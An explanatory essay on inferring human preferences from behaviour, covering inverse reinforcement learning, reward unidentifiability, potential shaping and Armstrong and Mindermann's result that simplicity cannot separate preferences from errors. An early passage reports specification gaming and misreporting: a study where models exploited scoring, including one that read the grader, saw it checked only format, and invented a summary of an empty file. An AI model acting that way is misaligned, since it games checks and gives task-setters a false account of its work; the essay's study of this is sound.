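# Inferring human preferences from behaviour and internal structure

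## What it means to infer a preference

Value learning is the attempt to give an AI system its goals by working out what people want. Engineers supply a method for inferring preferences from evidence, and the system then pursues whatever preferences the method infers. Most of the evidence used so far is behaviour, such as purchases, routes driven or answers to questions, though a brain scan or the state in which someone left a room may also be informative. People do not always do what they want, so anyone inferring preferences from behaviour has to decide which actions were mistakes.

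"Preference" here means a person's ranking of possible outcomes, whether or not the person ever acts on it. Formal work usually also requires the ranking to be complete and transitive, two standard conditions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. Completeness means the person can compare any two outcomes. Transitivity means someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Only a ranking that meets both conditions translates exactly into numbers, with a higher number for whatever the person prefers. Real people's rankings often don't meet them. For example, someone may have no answer to whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda.

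### Why not write the goals down?

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why stating a goal directly, instead of inferring it, is likely to go badly with a very capable machine. A machine told to rid human bodies of cancer without harming the patient could steal resources or kidnap people for trials without violating the instruction. Bill Hibbard had earlier suggested training a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then building a machine to maximise recognised happiness. Soares pointed out that the machine would score highest by making enormous numbers of cheap animatronic dolls, each just good enough to trigger the recogniser. Because Hibbard's goal counts smiling objects without regard to their size or moral worth, a strong optimiser can push both to extremes. Banning dolls, and then banning drugging people, would each rule out one method, but the machine would still maximise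 the same count.

Soares was writing about hypothetical machines, but weaker, existing ones show a similar fault. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models eight kinds of task in which unintended actions could earn a high score. Every model they tested took such actions at least some of the time in most of the tasks. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise some articles, found one of the files empty, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task cut the rate substantially, though not to zero. These models are no longer the newest, and an invented summary is a small harm. Still, they sometimes pursued a score that poorly reflected what the task-setters wanted.

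Better understanding alone would not fix this. Soares noted that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. A machine could likewise work out what its makers meant and still pursue the objective they wrote. A method for inferring preferences therefore solves only part of the problem, since someone must still build the system to act on them.

Engineers already routinely build systems that learn goals from people. One technique trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it arose for tasks where a reward is hard to design by hand. Google Maps learns from behaviour instead. Its engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice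 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, know of no larger published use of the method.

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) defines ambitious value learning as learning a utility function, an explicit score for how things go, from human behaviour. The aim is for an AI system to maximise this function so capably that people end up better off than they could have made themselves. The learned function has to be good enough to optimise without limit, because strong optimisation exploits whatever the function leaves out. Imitating people is not enough, because a perfect mimic would repeat their mistakes and perform no better than they do.

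Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a range of value learning. At the ambitious end is an AI that could keep pursuing a person's goals after that person's death. At the narrow end is an assistant that learns its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anybody. Christiano thought narrow value learning looked tractable. He was less sure about the ambitious kind, because he doubted that there is any unified thing that counts as "what I want" in many of the hard cases. If he is right, some of the preferences an ambitious learner tries to infer do not exist.

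### Ten evenings at a bakery

A woman says she wants to eat less sugar. Her way home passes a bakery, and over ten evenings she buys cake on seven and walks past on three. What does she want?

Researchers usually formalize such a question with a Markov decision process, a simplified model of someone acting over time. It has a set of states (she is outside the bakery, at home with cake, or at home without), a set of actions (buy, walk on) and transition probabilities. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, but a modeller can include history in the state, such as "outside the bakery, after a bad day".

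Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, lay out what else the problem needs. A reward function R gives each situation and action a number, R(s, a), and serves as the usual stand-in for preferences. A policy π is the full rule for what she would do in every situation. Written π(a | s), it is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and the ten evenings are a small sample from it. The planner p is whatever turns the one into the other:

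p(R) = π

Everything about how she gets from wanting to doing belongs to the planner, including her foresight, forgetfulness, false beliefs and impulses.

Regret measures what a policy costs her. If V(π, R) is the total reward she can expect from following π, then

Reg(π, R) = V(best, R) − V(π, R)

where "best" stands for the policy that earns the most under R.

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, runs the planner backwards: given π, or a sample of it, and some assumed p, find an R such that p(R) = π. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked on the case where the behaviour is optimal, so that p always returns a best policy. Since nobody behaves like that, much later work assumes Boltzmann rationality, on which a person picks better options more often without always picking the best:

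P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · R(s, a))

Where actions have later consequences, the long-run value of the action replaces R. β sets how reliably she chooses the option with the highest reward. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other are exp(β × the difference in reward). If she chooses cake seven times and a walk three times, an observer would estimate β times the difference as the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, caution that the formula models an inability to optimise, not learning. If she were still finding out whether she liked the cake, an observer would have to model that separately.

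The Boltzmann formula implies that she prefers cake, but only because it assumes she is more likely to choose the option she prefers. Without that assumption, at least three explanations fit her behaviour. She may want cake and choose rationally, walking past on the three evenings when she has already eaten. She may want to protect her health but be impulsive, so that the smell draws her in seven times in ten. Or she may want neither and go in out of long habit.

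The difference matters when somebody tries to help her. Suppose that each evening the action she would rather have taken is worth one point and the other is worth nothing, but that if she acts out of habit, both are worth nothing. Her regret over the ten evenings is then as follows.

| Account | Planner | Left to herself | Assistant delivers cake nightly | Assistant steers her past nightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
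| Wants cake | Acts well | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Wants health | Impulsive | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Wants neither | Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving her cake every night is a decent guess if she wants cake but the worst possible policy if she wants health, and her behaviour over the ten evenings looks the same in both cases.

Her remark about sugar seems to break the tie, since it might be an introspective report and only she has access to her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option, which is to treat such answers as more behaviour that other preferences, such as a wish for privacy or status, can influence. For example, a woman who wants cake may well tell people she is cutting down on sugar.

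### How much of her an observer can see

At minimum, an observer has a record of her behaviour, such as seven cakes bought over ten evenings. Her full policy would be far more informative, because it also covers what she would do in situations that never happened, such as if the price doubled, if the bakery moved one street over, or if she had to place her order at noon. Ng and Russell developed separate algorithms for the record and the policy, and found in both cases that a large set of reward functions made the behaviour optimal.

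Suppose her policy shows that she would decline cake at noon and buy it at six. Nothing in the policy identifies either choice as the mistake, though buying the cake looks impulsive and most people would favour her choice at noon. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general point that even perfect knowledge of a policy does not determine the reward function.

An observer might also see her internal structure, the computation that produces her behaviour. Here, that is whatever her brain does between the smell and the purchase. Different mechanisms can produce the same policy, so looking inside adds information that watching her behaviour can't. For example, the observer might find that nothing in her brain compares cake with no cake on the evenings she buys it, which would be evidence that she buys it out of habit. But neurons aren't labelled, so if two circuits push her towards opposite choices,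 the observer still has to decide which one carries a preference and which one interferes with it.

The last level of access combines any of these with assumptions about what counts as a mistake, for instance that her decisions at noon take priority over her actions at the door. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody could deduce from observation. They compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra premises.

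Normative assumptions are common. People constantly judge one another irrational and often agree in those judgements, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share some of the assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) observe in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that anyone who designs an algorithm to learn a reward function from human feedback assumes a model of human preferences, openly or not. Boltzmann rationality is one such model, but it describes the woman at the bakery poorly if she is impulsive.

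### A pattern in choices or a state of mind

So far we have assumed that a person's choices reflect something an observer can get right or wrong. One tradition in economics tries to do without this assumption. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson complained that much of even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". In *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), he described how "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern". If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the economist infers that she ranks the first at least as high. Samuelson added the condition that there must be a consistent pattern to reveal.

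Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that the common reading of the young Samuelson as a committed behaviourist is misleading, and that from about mid-1938 he favoured ordinal utility, which uses numbers only to express a ranking. The view that a preference is a pattern in choices is therefore safer to attribute to some of his successors. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes this view from two others also called revealed preference theory, a research programme for deriving utility functions from choice data and a rule that economists should admit only choices as evidence. Beck counts the economists Gul and Pesendorfer among those who hold the pattern view, and the philosophers Clarke, Vredenburgh and Thoma among its recent defenders. Sen, Hausman, Guala, and Dietrich and List reject it. For Hausman, a preference is a total subjective comparative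 evaluation, meaning a person's own ranking of the alternatives that takes into account everything she finds relevant.

Critics have two main arguments. The first is that an observer cannot infer preferences from choices without considering beliefs. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, and an observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's later choices badly. The second is that a preference cannot explain a choice if the preference is the choice itself. "She bought cake because she preferred cake" would then mean that she bought cake because she bought cake.

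Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) responds to the argument from belief by conceding that economists must describe the options partly in terms of the chooser's mental states. Sam, for example, chose something Sam took to be avocado. Thoma maintains that preference itself can still be behavioural. Part of the pattern view's appeal is that it lets economists ignore psychological detail, but Beck replies that they can do so just as well if they treat preferences as mental states and identify those states by their causal role.

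The pattern in a person's choices may be enough to forecast cake sales, but value learning, at least in its ambitious form, needs more because it has to allow for mistaken choices. If the woman's preference is only the pattern in her choices, then impulse can't be a rival explanation of the seven cakes, and she has no preference for health that she failed to act on. The mental-state view allows for such a failure, and also for preferences that no choice could express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions preferences for winning a particular lottery prize and for particular configurations of Paradise. A patient who can no longer act may still have preferences in this sense.

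## What choices reveal about a person assumed to be rational

Suppose an observer knows exactly how the woman at the bakery turns her preferences into actions, whether by always taking the best action available or by following the Boltzmann formula. This is the most favourable case for inferring preferences from behaviour. Even here, part of her reward function can be unidentifiable, meaning that reward functions that differ in that part predict exactly the same behaviour.

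### Which rewards fit a policy

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. If R is a list with one number per state, the policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

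(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π is the table of transition probabilities for following the policy, and P_a is the table for taking action a in every state. I is the identity matrix. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state onwards, so the inequality means switching to a for one step never helps her.

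A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy, and so is any other constant reward, because every action is then optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. That rules out constant rewards, but it is only a heuristic, because a woman who walks past the bakery may care only slightly about doing so.

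### Watching the same person elsewhere

Amin and Singh asked how much of this ambiguity an observer could remove by watching the same person in several environments. They call the part that always remains representational unidentifiability. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first set into the second, which changes only the zero point and the unit. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, but a person who had one would not mind what the observer guessed.

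Choosing better environments can remove only the experimental kind of unidentifiability. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which lies on some of those paths, is also rewarding, but less so. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route can show that y attracts it. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which limits how much more x can be worth than y.

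An experimenter who can build any environment at all can recover the whole reward function, up to rescaling, as precisely as they like. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying where it is and moving to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the candidates for best state. The same method finds the worst.
2. In every remaining state, offer a choice between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by binary search until the agent is close to indifferent.

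If the woman's worst outcome, going without food, is worth 0 and her best, cake, is worth 1, then a pear is worth 0.7 if she is indifferent between it and a 70 per cent chance of cake with no food otherwise. With 16 states, an observer can identify the best state using four environments and the worst using four more, then estimate every other state's value to within 0.01 using another seven. In general, the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

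Because nobody has that much control over a person's life, Amin and Singh also tested an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They applied a standard method to each of a hundred random mazes separately, and even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on some square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible was an effective way to identify the rewards.

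### Potential shaping

Amin and Singh attached rewards to states alone. If a reward can also depend on the action and on where it leads, there is a further ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the following change, called potential shaping, leaves optimal behaviour as it was:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. In effect, the person gains extra reward on entering a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. Over a whole path these gains and losses cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan that begins there. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from positive rescaling and similar changes, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to leave the best plans unchanged unless one knows more about the environment.

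A woman's evening has three states: the street, the bakery and home, where the evening ends. From the street she can go into the bakery or walk home along the river. The river walk is worth 5 to her, eating cake is worth 10, and nothing else has any value. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(street) = 4, Φ(bakery) = 10 and Φ(home) = 0.

| Step | True reward R | Added by shaping | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street to bakery (turn in) | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
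| Street to home (river walk) | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 |
| Bakery to home (eat cake, leave) | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Under R, entering the bakery is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the river walk is worth 5. Under R′, entering the bakery is worth 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 and the river walk is worth 1. The difference is 4 in both cases, so a woman who plans perfectly enters the bakery under either reward function. A Boltzmann-rational woman enters with odds of exp(4β) to 1 in both cases. Yet under R′ she enjoys stepping into the bakery and gets nothing from the cake.

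### When the environment changes

Now suppose the bakery has closed down. If she turns in, she finds a locked door and goes home by the main road, so she gets neither the cake nor the river walk. Turning in is worth 0 under her true reward and the river walk is still worth 5, so she should take the river walk.

Suppose an observer had stored the shaped reward by state and action only, as 5 for turning in and 1 for the river walk. An assistant that relied on those numbers would send her to the locked door, because the 5 includes an advance for arriving at the bakery and turning in no longer gets her there. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) identified this fault in learned rewards.

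Keeping the next state in the formula fixes the example. Turning in and ending up at home gets 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 and the river walk gets 1, which gives the correct gap of 5. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and positive rescaling rank all policies the same way under any transitions, provided the discount factor stays the same.

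However, the observer never saw her turn in and end up at home without cake, so has no evidence for the −4. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann-rational person's policy determines her reward function only up to potential shaping and one other change, which they call S′-redistribution. This moves reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. A result that never happens contributes nothing to the average, so its reward could be anything. They conclude that a reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment is not guaranteed to give the right policy in another, even if the transitions differ only slightly.

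Inference is much more reliable within the original environment. If the person really is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits her full policy ranks all policies correctly there. If she is perfectly optimal, the observer can tell which policies are best but usually not how the others compare, because she never shows which of two inferior actions she prefers.

Economists often want to predict what would happen in a changed environment. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely varied it much. Researchers estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. They predicted that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. If Skalse and Abate are right about transfer, choices under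 the old tax are not enough to support such a forecast, which must also rely on assumptions about the form of people's preferences.

One such assumption is that reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues proved that if this is also true of the real reward, and the transitions meet a certain condition, the assumption removes unwanted shaping and yields a reward function that works under any transitions. To represent the woman's pleasure in the river walk, the modeller would have to make the river path a state of its own. In simulated tasks where the environment changed after learning, rewards learned this way still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

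### Wrong assumptions about the person

Skalse and Abate also asked which mistakes about the planner still leave a usable reward function. Assuming the wrong β is one such mistake. The woman's choices over ten evenings determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 0.85, and one who assumes β = 2 infers about 0.42. Every other difference shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

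If an observer assumes a person is Boltzmann-rational and needs the complete ranking of policies, the only mistake that is safe in general is a wrong β. If the observer only needs the best policy, the Boltzmann assumption also works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the probabilities of the other actions. If the observer instead assumes the person is perfectly optimal, no mistake in that assumption is safe.

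Assuming a slightly wrong discount factor can lead an assistant to make the wrong choice for someone. Suppose the woman plans perfectly with a factor of 0.89, while the observer assumes 0.9. She turns in to the bakery, because 0.89 × 10 = 8.9 is more than the river's 5. Shaping the true reward function with Φ(bakery) = −1000 and the other potentials at zero gives another reward function that fits her behaviour. Under it, entering the bakery has a reward of −900 and eating the cake has a reward of 1,010. At the assumed factor, turning in is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9, the same as under the true reward function. At her real factor it is worth −900 + 898.9 = −1.1, so an assistant planning for her would choose the river.

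The error in the discount factor was only 0.01, but the potential multiplied it by a thousand, and potentials can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. They measure the damage as a distance between two reward functions, from 0 when both rank policies identically to 1 when the rankings are opposite. With even a tiny error in the discount factor, this distance can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same holds for errors about the transitions, such as a wrong estimate of how often the bakery is open.

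These are worst-case results, and a learning method that favours small or simple rewards might never propose one as absurd as −900 for entering a bakery. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates can help. If each candidate rewards only a single transition, for example, no two differ by shaping and the theorem about discounting no longer applies. But the true reward function has to be among the candidates, and this restriction would exclude the woman's, because she enjoys both cake and the river. Assuming the wrong kind of discounting is also likely in practice. All the standard models discount at a constant rate, whereas much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, that is, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.

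### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Later work has looked for better ways to choose among the rewards that fit. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study a relative of the Boltzmann model in which the person gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied and her rewards may change over time. They start from a known formula for every reward function that produces a given policy:

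r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

E is the average over possible next states, and ν can take any value for each state at each time, except that it must be zero after the last choice. On the last evening, then, a woman who buys cake with probability 0.7 has a reward of log 0.7 + ν for buying cake and log 0.3 + ν for walking past. These rewards are −0.36 and −1.20 if ν = 0, and 1.64 and 0.80 if ν = 2. Her choices determine the difference between the two rewards, 0.85, but not how large each one is.

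Shehab and colleagues then look for the reward function that changes least often over time, or the one that needs the fewest underlying features. They give an algorithm that solves the first problem exactly in polynomial time. Both criteria are sensible if people's tastes are stable and fairly simple, but the choices do not establish that they are. In their example, someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

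### How much data it takes

Most of these theorems assume a fully known policy, but a real observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error in the reward parameters estimated from n demonstrations falls in proportion to 1/n. A hundred times as many demonstrations therefore cut the error itself by a factor of ten. The paper also proves that no method can do much better when the model is right and the transitions are deterministic.

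The gap between the person's behaviour and the behaviour that the learned reward predicts also shrinks like 1/n. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only like 1/√n, so making the bound ten times smaller took a hundred times the data instead of ten times. The new results assume that the transitions are known and that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. They also give little or no weight to errors in the reward that barely affect behaviour, so the ambiguities above remain. If no reward in the chosen class explains the behaviour, the estimate still converges to the best-fitting reward in that class, which may not be what the person wants.

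Some preferences are hard to infer from any realistic sample of choices. Someone who slightly prefers cake might buy it 50.1 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.9 per cent. Skalse and Abate use such nearly indifferent people to prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. However, a person this close to indifferent loses very little from the wrong choice.

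### The planner is given

All these results assume that the planner is known, at least up to a few parameters such as β and γ. Rawat and Rust note that both inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics assume that people maximise expected reward. But an observer doesn't know a real person's planner. If the woman wants health but is impulsive, an observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will misread her preferences. Skalse and Abate's more permissive result does not cover her either, because the action she takes most often is not the one she thinks best. Watching her for ten thousand more evenings would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer, and offering her gambles at the bakery door might measure the strength of her impulse instead of her preference. To do better, the observer would have to infer her planner as well as her reward function, possibly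 from the same choices.

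## Why choices alone cannot separate preferences from errors

An observer who doesn't know how the woman at the bakery turns her preferences into actions must infer both her reward function and her planner from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether any amount of behaviour would be enough to do this. They found that even an observer who already knows her environment and her full policy, and so has nothing left to learn by watching her, can't tell what she wants.

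### Any reward function fits any behaviour

A decomposition of her policy π is a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. In other words, someone with those preferences and that way of acting on them would do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

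To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The second part is true by definition, since a policy that a planner can produce is one that it returns for some reward function. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and only those planners that could never produce it.

The theorem is about policies that pick one definite action in each state. It still covers a woman who buys cake on seven evenings in ten, because a modeller can define the state to include whatever determines her choice. Watching her in other environments, as Amin and Singh's experimenter did to narrow down a rational person's rewards, doesn't separate her preferences from her errors either, because a planner can be a rule for what she does in every environment.

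### The same seven cakes with the sign reversed

The Boltzmann formula has a similar problem, though it is a less odd model of a person than a planner that ignores its input. She buys cake seven times in ten, which determines only the product of β and the difference in value between cake and going home (about 0.85), not either factor separately.

As long as β is positive, changing it only rescales her preference. But β can also be negative, which describes someone who picks worse options more often than better ones. If β = 1, cake is worth 0.85 more to her than going home, and if β = −1, it is worth 0.85 less. Both accounts give her a 70 per cent chance of buying cake each evening, so observing 10,000 evenings instead of ten would not help to tell them apart.

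If β = 1, an assistant that delivers cake every night gains her about 2.5 points over the ten evenings, because she would otherwise have gone without cake on three of them. If β = −1, she already loses 5.9 points when she chooses for herself, and the assistant makes her lose another 2.5.

The assumption that β is always positive fails for a woman who wants health but is impulsive. At the bakery door she behaves as if β were −1, even if she chooses sensibly everywhere else. If the sign can differ between kinds of decision, then ten kinds that don't affect one another give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, and each has a reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly.

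A difference in beliefs can have the same effect in someone who acts rationally. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She has a full house that only four tens could beat, and she calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he does have them. In this hand, one reward function is the negative of the other.

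### How much a wrong guess could cost

Now suppose an assistant has to act without knowing which reward function is hers. If π is the assistant's policy, then

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could ever lose. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a machine that observes a reward signal that may be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of what an ideal planner would have done.

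The proof compares a reward function with its negative. Suppose cake is worth 1 and going home is worth −1. Over ten evenings the best possible total is 10 and the worst is −10, so the largest possible loss is 20. An assistant that arranges cake on k evenings scores 2k − 10, which is 20 − 2k below the best. If her real preferences are the reverse, it falls short by 2k instead. The two losses add up to 20, so one must be at least 10. Arranging cake on five evenings limits the loss to 10 in either case, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

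This is a worst case, with no estimate of how likely it is. An assistant with good reason to think that one of the two reward functions is far more probable should act on that belief, but her behaviour can't provide the reason.

### Three explanations that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" decompositions that anyone could construct from a person's policy without knowing any psychology. In the table, the woman makes one decision on each of ten evenings.

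| Planner | Reward function | Her regret | How an assistant would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | 0 | Nothing makes any difference |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | 0 | Make sure she does what she would have done anyway |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | 10 | Stop her doing anything she would have done |

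The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both the planner and the reward negated. For any planner p, the negated planner −p produces from R the behaviour that p produces from −R. Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), the original behaviour.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists set aside absurd hypotheses that fit the data by preferring simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost always need a program not much shorter than the list itself. A learner with a simplicity prior initially gives simpler hypotheses more weight,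 typically halving the weight for each extra bit of program.

The degenerate pairs turn out to be nearly as simple as any pair that fits:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits her behaviour and write the program for it.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The result is her policy.
3. Add a few lines that turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "give 1 for the action this policy picks and 0 for any other".

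However complicated she is, the additions are no longer than some constant c, so all three degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum complexity. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so the complexities of these two pairs also differ by at most c. The change is much like writing "minimise cost" instead of "maximise reward", where neither version is obviously shorter.

These proofs assume a programming language in which the added steps are short. They are short in ordinary languages, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. But someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the woman's true planner and reward function, and every other pair needs an enormous program. Switching between two languages changes complexities by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large,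 and defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable for their purposes if c seems intuitively low enough.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent planner is still near the minimum, because it doesn't use the reward function and takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but allow mixtures, such as treating the woman as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

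Machine learning researchers usually use regularisation to penalise models that fit their data in complicated ways. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's earlier, less formal version of the theorem, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every kind of regularisation. Shah still took the result as a sign that regularisation would fail too.

### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

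The sensible pair is the one that matches human judgements about what the woman wants and where she goes wrong. Occam's razor would favour a degenerate pair over it only if the sensible pair were considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. The argument so far does not prove that it is. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and offer three qualitative arguments for it.

Human errors are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of anchoring bias. A sensible planner, meaning a model of how people turn preferences into choices, has to specify how strong this effect is in every situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also depend on who makes them. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically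 different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer in some well-known gambling puzzles. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. People have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates preferences from mistakes.

These arguments leave open the possibility that the sensible pair is very complicated and still the simplest way to produce her behaviour. If her brain combines wants with an error-prone process for pursuing them, the shortest program for her policy might do the same. Every degenerate pair would then contain that program plus the extra lines. If the extra lines took 20 bits, the sensible pair would start out about a million times as likely as each degenerate pair.

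Armstrong answers that the sensible pair contains information the degenerate pairs lack. Under the degenerate pairs, her regret is either zero or the same at every step. Under the sensible pair it varies from one situation to the next, so a program for that pair must be long enough to produce both her policy and this pattern of errors. The errors would add little length if a simple rule could derive them from the policy, but nobody has found one. This is only weak evidence that no such rule exists, since people often take a long time to find simple rules. A better reason to doubt that Occam's razor would select the sensible pair is that the shortest program for her behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward function. It might have dozens of interacting parts, and someone would have to decide which of them an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

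The reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the 2018 NeurIPS conference raised related doubts. One called the result about simplicity novel and important, but objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had simply assumed in the submitted draft that the pattern of errors was complex even given the policy. The same reviewer pointed out that the constant could be large, in which case a huge number of other pairs would also count as "among the simplest". Their response persuaded this reviewer that the assumption was plausible, but not that the regret bound added much to the one Everitt and colleagues had proved. Another reviewer complained that the paper includes no human performing a task. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, which is about real people, but not of Theorem 1, which already assumes the observer has perfect data.

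### Why physics can ignore the same problem

If the argument worked, it might seem to undermine science as well. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe by supposing that it began as an empty void and that the only law of nature is a list of everything that happens, but physicists do not worry much about such theories.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but that doesn't matter for making predictions, because both theories make the same ones. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters, because an AI that maximised one would act very differently from an AI that maximised the other.

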